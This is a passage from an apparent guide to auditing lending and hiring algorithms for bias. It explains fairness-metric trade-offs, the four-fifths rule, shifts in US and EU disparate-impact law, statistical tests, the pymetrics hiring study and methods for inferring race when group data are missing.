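| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 2,250 | 225 | 90% | 0.75 |
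| Equalised odds | 2,625 | 600 | 77% | 0.88 |
| Demographic parity | 3,000 | at least 600 | at most 80% | 1.00 |

The second target would take a better model, because the lender would have to approve 225 more good payers from among the people it now refuses, but only 25 more defaulters. To reach equalised odds, it would have to approve 400 more defaulters to match the rate at which it approves them in group A. It could also reach equal opportunity by refusing another 450 good payers in group A. That would close the gap without helping anyone in group B, so an auditor should look at each group's rate as well as the gap between them.

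Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that also appears in California's inventory. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Here the "positive" is the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone wrongly rated high risk. For the lender, the equivalent is an applicant who deserved approval but was refused.

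In ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, p / (1 − p), was therefore about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had detected reoffenders equally well in both, its false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high risk, which widened the gap. Chouldechova still found a significant imbalance at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low.

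*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, good payers have the same average score, g, in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score, d, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its repayment rate, p, so for this lender 0.8 = 0.8g + 0.2d and 0.6 = 0.6g + 0.4d. Subtracting the equations gives g − d = 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, every good payer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same p. This applies to any way of assigning scores, including a loan officer's judgement.

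### What the theorems leave possible

The identity for yes-or-no decisions allows slightly more exceptions than the theorem about scores. A lender that approved only people certain to repay would have 100% precision and no false positives. If it approved 75% of good payers in each group, it would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, though its predictions would be far from perfect. The groups would still differ in the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which would be 50% in group A and 27% in group B.

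Some smaller sets of metrics are compatible in general. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) covers six common metrics for yes-or-no decisions and identifies 12 compatible combinations, seven pairs and five sets of three, to which no other metric on the list can be added. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the groups must match at every possible score instead of at one threshold, any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration conflict, unless the score is perfect or carries no information about the outcome.

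Allowing small gaps between groups can ease the conflict more than one might expect. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score which nearly meets their conditions must be close to perfect prediction or to equal p, but they did not explore how much room that leaves in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined this using calculations and experiments on five real datasets. It found many models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were all close across groups, even when p differed moderately. Suppose the example lender could approve 80% of good payers in each group, with 95% precision in group A and 90% in group B. The false positive rates would be 16.8% and 13.3%, so none of the three metrics would differ by more than 5 points. The lender would need a more accurate model to achieve this, and there would still be a wide gap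 that those metrics do not measure, because 49% of refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 26% in group B.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why gaps tend to move like this. They prove that a weighted sum of the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and the share of good payers among refused applicants equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between good payers and defaulters. For the example lender, about half of this total comes from the gap among refused applicants and the rest from the gaps in true and false positive rates. A fix that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only shift the total from one gap to another. In their tests on the COMPAS data, standard bias-reduction tools tended to shrink one gap, widen another and raise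 the total, because predictions got worse. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so a small total does not prove that each gap is small.

The theorems also take p as given, but people may behave differently if the consequences of a decision change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that an institution could in theory adjust those consequences until p is the same in both groups, which would remove the conflict. However, the same decision may then carry different rewards or penalties for different groups. Income-scaled fines are a precedent for this, but a US lender that set interest rates by race would be breaking the law.

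Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that a model can pass any finite list of metrics and still fail another, as long as the groups' data differ at all. They count every such difference as potential unfairness, including ones nobody would complain about, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Still, it is a good reason for an auditor never to write "the system is fair" and to report specific findings instead, such as "the true positive rates differ by 9 points".

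### Choosing a metric for a decision

A system usually can't satisfy every metric, so the auditor has to propose one or two as criteria and report the others. The choice depends mostly on which mistake does the most harm and who suffers it.

When help is scarce, the worst mistake is usually to pass over someone who needs it. Bell and colleagues give the example of a high school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. An auditor would compare true positive rates, meaning the share of struggling pupils in each group who get a tutor. The school may also want to help equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils, which needs a separate metric.

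For punishment, the worst mistake is to penalise someone who would have done nothing wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore favours equal false positive rates for detention, with reoffending as the "positive". Chouldechova shows how these rates directly affect time served. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and 40% of non-reoffenders in one group get that rating against 20% in the other, the first group's non-reoffenders serve 2.4 months more on average. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A high-risk rating is then a benefit, and the main concern is people wrongly rated low-risk, who miss out on that support. The auditor therefore has to choose a metric for each decision, even when several decisions use the same model's score.

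In credit, equal opportunity is a sensible main criterion, because good payers who are refused have the clearest claim to have been treated unfairly. Auditors can then use precision or calibration to check that the lender has not closed the gap between groups by lending to people who will default. Equalised odds fits credit poorly, given the 400 extra defaults in the example. If underwriters read the scores directly, calibration becomes essential, as it is for a doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score.

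Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring, since an employer may want, or the law may require, similar proportions from each group. It is also practical, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so selection rates are often all an auditor can compute. If the job has a genuine requirement, such as a licence, the auditor can compare selection rates among the candidates who meet it.

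The auditor should write down the reasons for choosing a metric before calculating anything. These should cover which decision counts as favourable, which mistake matters most and to whom, whether the law requires a particular metric, and what the organisation gives up by choosing this one. Otherwise, someone who had already seen the example lender's figures could choose precision and report no gap.

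### Who should make the choice

Some of these reasons are moral judgements, and there is a good argument that this makes the choice political as well as technical. Penn and Patty point out that the metrics do not specify whose errors matter or how harm grows with mistakes. They compare the problem to asking a statistician whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. One group may gain from equal error rates and another from equal precision. If the example lender moved from predictive parity to equalised odds, group B would get 625 more loans and the lender would have 400 more defaults. Whoever picks the metric decides who bears such losses, and statistical skill does not give anyone the authority to make that decision alone.

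Calibration is too easy to satisfy to be the only test of discrimination. The lender could give everyone in group B a score of 0.6, the group's average. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.8 the lender would refuse all 2,400 good payers in the group. Some still argue that an auditor should check calibration and treat gaps in the other metrics as facts about the groups. Their reason is that error rates depend on the base rate p, so they can differ between groups even when the model treats everyone alike, a problem known as infra-marginality. However, p can itself be biased, since arrest figures, for example, partly reflect where the police look.

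Building better models would reduce disparity but would not settle which metric to use. According to Elzayn and Goldin, greater accuracy shrinks the total disparity. Some remains in any realistic system, however, and they say their mathematical identity cannot determine how to divide it. Legislatures have decided part of the question by banning discrimination, but a ban does not specify which ratio to compute. The US proposal to drop disparate impact from the lending rules suggests that the legal answer can also change with the government.

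One way to choose a metric is to ask the people affected. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, had 26 people without AI training assess a credit model, choosing which features to protect and a metric for each. Of 128 choices, 31 were for counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric, 28 for metrics the participants designed themselves and 20 for equal opportunity. Nobody chose demographic parity. Most participants used different metrics for different features. The researchers presented counterfactual fairness in a simplified form, with everything else about the applicant held fixed, which a model can satisfy by not using the feature as an input.

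Demographic parity also has little support in other studies. In a job-matching study, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), participants fell into five clusters, and only one tended to prioritize the impact ratio. When participants in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) assessed a medical model for racial bias, they gave equal predictions overall a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for metrics that took surgeons' decisions into account. The weights were much closer together for gender.

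People's preferences also vary with the decision and with what they know. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, people wanted loan decisions to reflect repayment rates, bail decisions to have equal false positive rates, and predictions of child maltreatment to have equal true and false positive rates. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people to rate invented cancer-detection models. Participants preferred equal accuracy for two racial groups, but after learning that models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer to keep the difference. The researchers recruited through an engineering department, student residences and data-science networks, so the results are weak evidence of what patients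 think.

These samples are small and nobody in them stood to lose a loan, so a real lender can't rely on them to settle the matter. Discussion doesn't necessarily produce a workable answer. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), three groups of six people negotiated over metrics for a credit model and typically compromised by combining several, but the theorems may make it impossible to satisfy them all at once. Consultation is better at bringing out objections that the auditor had not thought of. For example, one of Luo and colleagues' participants objected that the credit model considered whether an applicant had given a phone number.

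Auditors will often find that nobody has chosen a metric. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Ten reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, and only one described using metrics to work out what the requirements should be. An auditor who quietly chooses a metric is judging the system by a standard that management never adopted. It is better to report the missing decision as a finding, show management the drawbacks of each option and whom it would affect, and have a senior manager or the board sign off on the choice before testing begins.

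## From a number to a finding: thresholds, sample size and level of detail

Even a process that treats everyone alike will seldom select two groups at exactly the same rate, so once management has agreed on a metric, the auditor still needs to decide how large a gap counts as a finding. For selection rates, the usual US threshold for adverse impact (also called disparate impact) is 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule.

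### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to tell employers how to use hiring tests lawfully. It helps the agencies decide which employers to look at more closely. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. The agencies wrote the rule for employment, so a lender that uses it is applying it outside its original purpose.

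Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, does not contain the four-fifths rule. The Supreme Court first read it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer had required high school diplomas and test scores that had little to do with the work. Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer can therefore act lawfully while failing the four-fifths rule, and can lose in court despite meeting it.

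The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or refusals. Suppose a fraud check clears 98% of one group's benefit claims and 95% of another's. The impact ratio is 0.97, but the second group's claims are two and a half times as likely to be stopped. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court accepted that a drug test had a disparate impact on Black police officers although almost everyone passed it, because the gap was statistically significant. When a system approves nearly everybody, an auditor should compare refusal rates too.

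### Disparate-impact law in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. According to Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact, with limited exceptions, leaving complainants to file their own lawsuits.

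In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who can be liable for unequal outcomes alone will protect themselves by basing decisions on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court for doing so. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, so a statistical gap could still serve as evidence of intent. An employer would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

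The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026), and has sent the withdrawal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, other agencies could go on interpreting and applying the Guidelines as before. The statutory test would also stay in place, and private plaintiffs could still use it.

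Several states are moving the other way. From 1 January 2027, Illinois employers can violate state law through unintended discriminatory effects, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026). New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect on 15 December 2025, and Morgan Lewis, in *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), expects enforcement to concentrate on automated screening, including AI hiring tools. The state also bans disparate impact in lending, according to Jaworski and Bernstein's *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers* (2026). Some states have formally adopted the federal Guidelines, according to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, so the four-fifths rule may survive there even if every federal agency drops it.

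An auditor in the US therefore still has good reason to calculate the ratio. They should also record which step of the process produced the gap, because both the statute and the Justice Department's narrower reading of it focus on a particular practice.

### Could the gap be chance?

The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. Then

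z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top line is the gap, and the bottom line is the size of gap that chance typically produces. If both groups have the same probability of selection, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call a gap statistically significant when z is outside that range.

Suppose a small employer selects 20 of 40 applicants from one group and 15 of 40 from another, so the selection rates differ by 0.125. The overall rate is 35/80 = 0.4375, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4375 × 0.5625 × 2/40) = 0.111, and z = 0.125/0.111 = 1.1. The table compares this result with one for a large employer.

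| | Small employer | Large employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group selected | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Second group selected | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 4,750 of 10,000 (47.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| z | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −9 to 34 points | 1.1 to 3.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.45 to 1.24 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The small employer breaks the four-fifths rule, but its gap is not statistically significant. Selecting one more person from the second group would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8, which meets the rule. The large employer meets the rule easily, but its gap is hard to explain by chance.

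An auditor who demands both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z would report neither case, and would lose useful information. The confidence intervals are more informative. An interval is a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, and the method produces ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. For the gap between two rates it is

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂]

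The small employer's interval runs from a 9-point advantage for the second group to a 34-point disadvantage. The auditor should report that the question is open and collect more data. The large employer's gap is real but small, and amounts to 250 fewer selections than the second group would have had at the first group's rate. Management has to decide whether that is acceptable, which can't be determined from a p-value.

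A statistical test is useful even when the auditor has every decision the organisation made instead of a sample. Next year's applicants will be different people, and a gap that came from this year's particular mix may not return.

### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Suppose the small employer's process really does select 50% of one group and 37.5% of the other. With 40 applicants in each group, the z-test would give a significant result only about 20% of the time. In the other 80% of audits, a careless auditor would write "no evidence of bias" despite the gap.

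For groups of equal size, a rough formula gives the number of applicants needed in each group for 80% power:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / gap²

Detecting a gap of 12.5 points around a rate of 44% takes about 250 people in each group. Halving the gap quadruples that number, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The auditor should do this calculation before testing, using the smallest gap the organisation would want to know about. If the sample is too small to detect that gap, the auditor should say so in the report.

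### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no real gap exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a gap counts only if its p-value, meaning the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but causes the auditor to miss many real gaps.

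The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the gaps the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m. The auditor then reports the gap with that p-value and every gap before it in the list. Suppose five jobs have these p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank/5 × 0.05) |
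| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report four jobs. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves three, and Bonferroni leaves one. The auditor can reasonably treat the three as findings and still look into the fourth, since a closer look takes little effort and a missed disparity may go on for years.

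The four-fifths rule has a similar problem because it compares every group with the one that has the highest success rate. If all five applicants in a small group succeed, that group's rate is 100% and every other group may appear to suffer adverse impact. The auditor should choose a comparison group large enough to have a stable rate.

### Totals that hide disparities

Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and 500 people from each of two groups apply for each.

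| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First job | 300 (60%) | 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Second job | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs break the four-fifths rule, with a z of about 6.9 each, yet the groups' overall selection rates are equal. Someone from group X who wants the first job gains nothing from group X's advantage in the second. Barcelona's job-placement service showed a milder version of this pattern: men and women had similar overall hiring rates but were shortlisted unequally for full-time jobs. Totals can also show a gap that does not exist within any category, as they did with the lender's income bands.

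The natural level for the test is the one at which somebody makes the decision, which in hiring is usually the job. But finer detail means smaller samples. If the disparities run in the same direction, the auditor can recover statistical power with the Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the number of people selected from a group in each job with the number expected at equal selection rates, then adds up the differences. If ten jobs each have 20 of 40 applicants selected from one group and 15 of 40 from another, the combined z is about 3.5, although each job alone gives only 1.1. The test would detect no disparity in the two-job example, where the differences cancel, so the auditor also needs the separate results.

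### The pymetrics study

The largest demonstration of this problem in a real system concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data agreement gave pymetrics no right to edit or veto the research.

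Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

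Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-score was at least 1.96.

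| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |

The correction removes nearly all the Hispanic cases but leaves 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. These made up 10.6% of positions but received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. This may be partly because the test has more power for positions with many applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

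Grouping the positions by occupation again hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just within the rule, although 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the researchers, said the pattern was roughly like a model favouring a group for warehouse jobs and disfavouring it for finance jobs. These opposing effects only partly cancelled out, since Black applicants had the lowest overall rate of the four groups.

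These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it did so for seven of them. A model that passes a bias test on its developers' data can still fail on the people who actually apply, so an employer should test the model on its own applicants. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 seems to suggest otherwise, because its example of an audit with a vendor's data appears to combine different positions and even different employers.

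About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimate adverse impact as a result, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave one. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. Small samples also limit what the test could detect. When a group of 30 is compared with a very large group selected at a rate of 58%, z reaches 1.96 only once the smaller group's rate falls to about 40%, a ratio of 0.7, so the test would miss a ratio of 0.75.

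The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the study does not establish that any employer broke the law. It also applies a US standard to applicants from many countries, and London is the most common city in the data.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An employer can't tell from its own bias figures whether the people it rejects get a chance elsewhere. Among people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were independent and every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% (0.418⁴) would receive none. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received none, though independent decisions would almost never reject someone from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected from every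 position they applied for than independent decisions would produce.

Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a second application could repeat the same test. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people would need to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

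For comparison, they examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. This comparison makes a weaker case against sharing a vendor than it seems to, because the invented applications were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers acting separately would often reject the same weak candidates. Their study can't separate that effect from faults common to pymetrics' models. A deployer's auditor cannot see other employers' decisions, but can ask the vendor whether those employers use the same model.

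### Intersectional groups

Separate audits by sex and by race can both miss a disparity that affects, say, Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four subgroups apply for a job.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group X | 60 | 42 | 51% |
| Group Y | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Both groups | 60% | 51% | |

The impact ratio is 0.85 for women and 0.85 for group X. Both meet the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is statistically significant (z = 1.8). The ratio for women in group X is 0.70 (z = 2.5 against any other subgroup). The disparity is concentrated in this subgroup, so it looks smaller when the audit compares all women or all of group X.

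Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but it lets the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this removes some of the people the law is meant to protect. In the census figures they cite for New York City, eight of the 16 combinations of race and sex are each below 2%, including Native American women and multiracial men, and these eight together contain about 346,000 people. Both work for Eticas, which sells such audits, but their objection is sound.

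A percentage is also the wrong kind of limit, because the size of the gap a test can detect depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to detect a gap of about 3 points. The auditor of 500 applicants must include a group of ten, which is too small to detect anything but an enormous gap.

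Very small groups need an exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, because the z-test's approximation is unreliable for them. Suppose an employer selects half of all applicants but only one of the eight from a small subgroup. If each of the eight had a 50% chance, the employer would select one or none 3.5% of the time, which is a reason to look further. It would select two or fewer 14% of the time. The auditor can also combine several years of data for the same job, or use a multilevel model, which draws a small group's estimate towards the overall pattern unless the group's own data are strong. If the interval is still wide, the auditor should publish it and read the individual files rather than drop the group, which would hide the uncertainty.

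### Scores and the employer's real cut-off

Many hiring tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, Local Law 144 replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median score for everyone in the data. This lets an auditor test a tool without knowing how an employer uses it, but few employers interview half of their applicants, so the gap between groups may be different at the cutoff an employer actually uses.

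Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 50 in group X and 52 in group Y. The overall median is 51.

| Cut-off | Group X above it | Group Y above it | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 84.1% | 88.5% | 0.95 |
| 51 (the median) | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 8.1% | 11.5% | 0.70 |
| 72 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0.61 |

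The tool passes if the cutoff is the median score, but fails if an employer accepts only about the top 10%. The two-point difference between the averages is the same in both cases, but it lowers the ratio more when the cutoff is higher. If one group's scores are also more spread out than the other's, the ratio can be 1.0 at the median and far below 0.8 at a higher cutoff.

Some pymetrics clients used its scores to divide recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used them to sort all applicants into five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues could use a single cut-off of 0.5 because they were mainly studying rejection, but an employer that interviews only the "highly recommended" needs the ratio for that category. The auditor should take the cut-off from the decision log and recalculate the ratio whenever the employer changes it. If the employer has no fixed cut-off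 and interviews the 20 highest scorers for each job, the auditor should count who was among the 20.

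## When group membership or true outcomes are missing

The calculations so far relied on knowing each applicant's group and whether they would have repaid. In practice, deployers often don't know the group, and a lender cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Getting the group data

US companies that issue credit cards or car loans must not discriminate by race, yet they generally may not ask applicants what race they are. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes one exception. A lender may invite applicants to volunteer their race if it explains that the answer will not affect the decision and that it collects the data only to check compliance. In the EU, data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list (Holstege,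 Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*), so a European auditor can usually compare men with women but may have no data on ethnic groups.

Where the law allows it, asking people which group they belong to is the best method, because they know. But many don't answer, as in the pymetrics hiring data. The deployer knows what it decided about everyone, so the auditor can check whether the people who answered are typical by comparing selection rates. If the deployer selected 55% of those who answered and 40% of those who didn't, a bias figure based only on those who answered may not hold for all applicants.

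A national statistics office may also be able to help. The deployer sends it a list of cases, and the office matches them to its own records and returns only totals for each group. An auditor in the Netherlands obtained ethnic data this way for the student-finance case described below.

### What EU law now allows

The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems (roughly, the vendors) use special categories of data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted an amending law whose new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use such data only where strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The permission already applies, although the duties for high-risk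 systems have been postponed.

The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It could cite Zaccour and colleagues' finding that synthetic records understated every real gap. It must replace names with codes, limit reuse of the data, and control and document access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data, which suits an internal audit but appears to rule out sending the records to the vendor for testing.

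Article 4a does not require anyone to test for bias, so an auditor cannot cite it against a deployer that has never tested. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects the article to give companies a clearer route to testing recruitment and credit scoring for bias, but adds that they must still comply with the general data protection rules.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

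When US auditors have no race data, they commonly estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables that show how common each surname is within each racial group and where the members of each group live. For each group it multiplies three numbers:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(place | group) × P(group)

Suppose group X is 80% of the population and group Y is 20%. A certain surname belongs to 1 in 1,000 people in X and 4 in 1,000 in Y. A certain district is home to 1 in 10,000 people in X and 2 in 10,000 in Y. Multiplying each group's population share by its two rates, without the common denominators, gives 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 for X and 0.2 × 4 × 2 = 1.6 for Y. Someone with that surname in that district therefore has a 1.6/(0.8 + 1.6) = 67% chance of belonging to Y. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity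 Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), someone named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. This condition does not quite hold. The census category "Asian", for instance, includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) report in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the probabilities are still fairly accurate in practice. But even accurate probabilities can produce a badly wrong estimate of a gap between groups, depending on how the auditor uses them.

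This example, adapted from Chen and colleagues, uses two neighbourhoods and no surnames. The auditor knows that 70% of people in the richer neighbourhood belong to X and 70% in the poorer one belong to Y, but can see only the last column.

| | Group X approved | Group Y approved | Everyone approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer neighbourhood | 63 of 70 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 84 of 100 |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 36 of 100 |
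| Both | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 | |

The true gap is 36 percentage points. One approach, thresholding, assigns each person to their most likely group, so everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as X and everyone in the poorer one as Y. This gives a gap of 84 − 36 = 48 points, which is too large because the method counts the members of Y most likely to get a loan, those in the richer neighbourhood, as X.

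The other approach, weighting, counts each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of X and 0.3 of a member of Y. The estimated approval rate is then 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 36% = 69.6% for X and 50.4% for Y, a gap of only 19 points. Weighting treats neighbours as equally likely to be approved whatever their race, so it misses the 20-point gap within each neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error, which in this example is 0.7 × 0.3 × 20 points, divided by each group's share of the population (0.5), or 8.4 points in each group's rate.

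In tests on real mortgage applications, thresholding generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it. A US regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerated the disparity.

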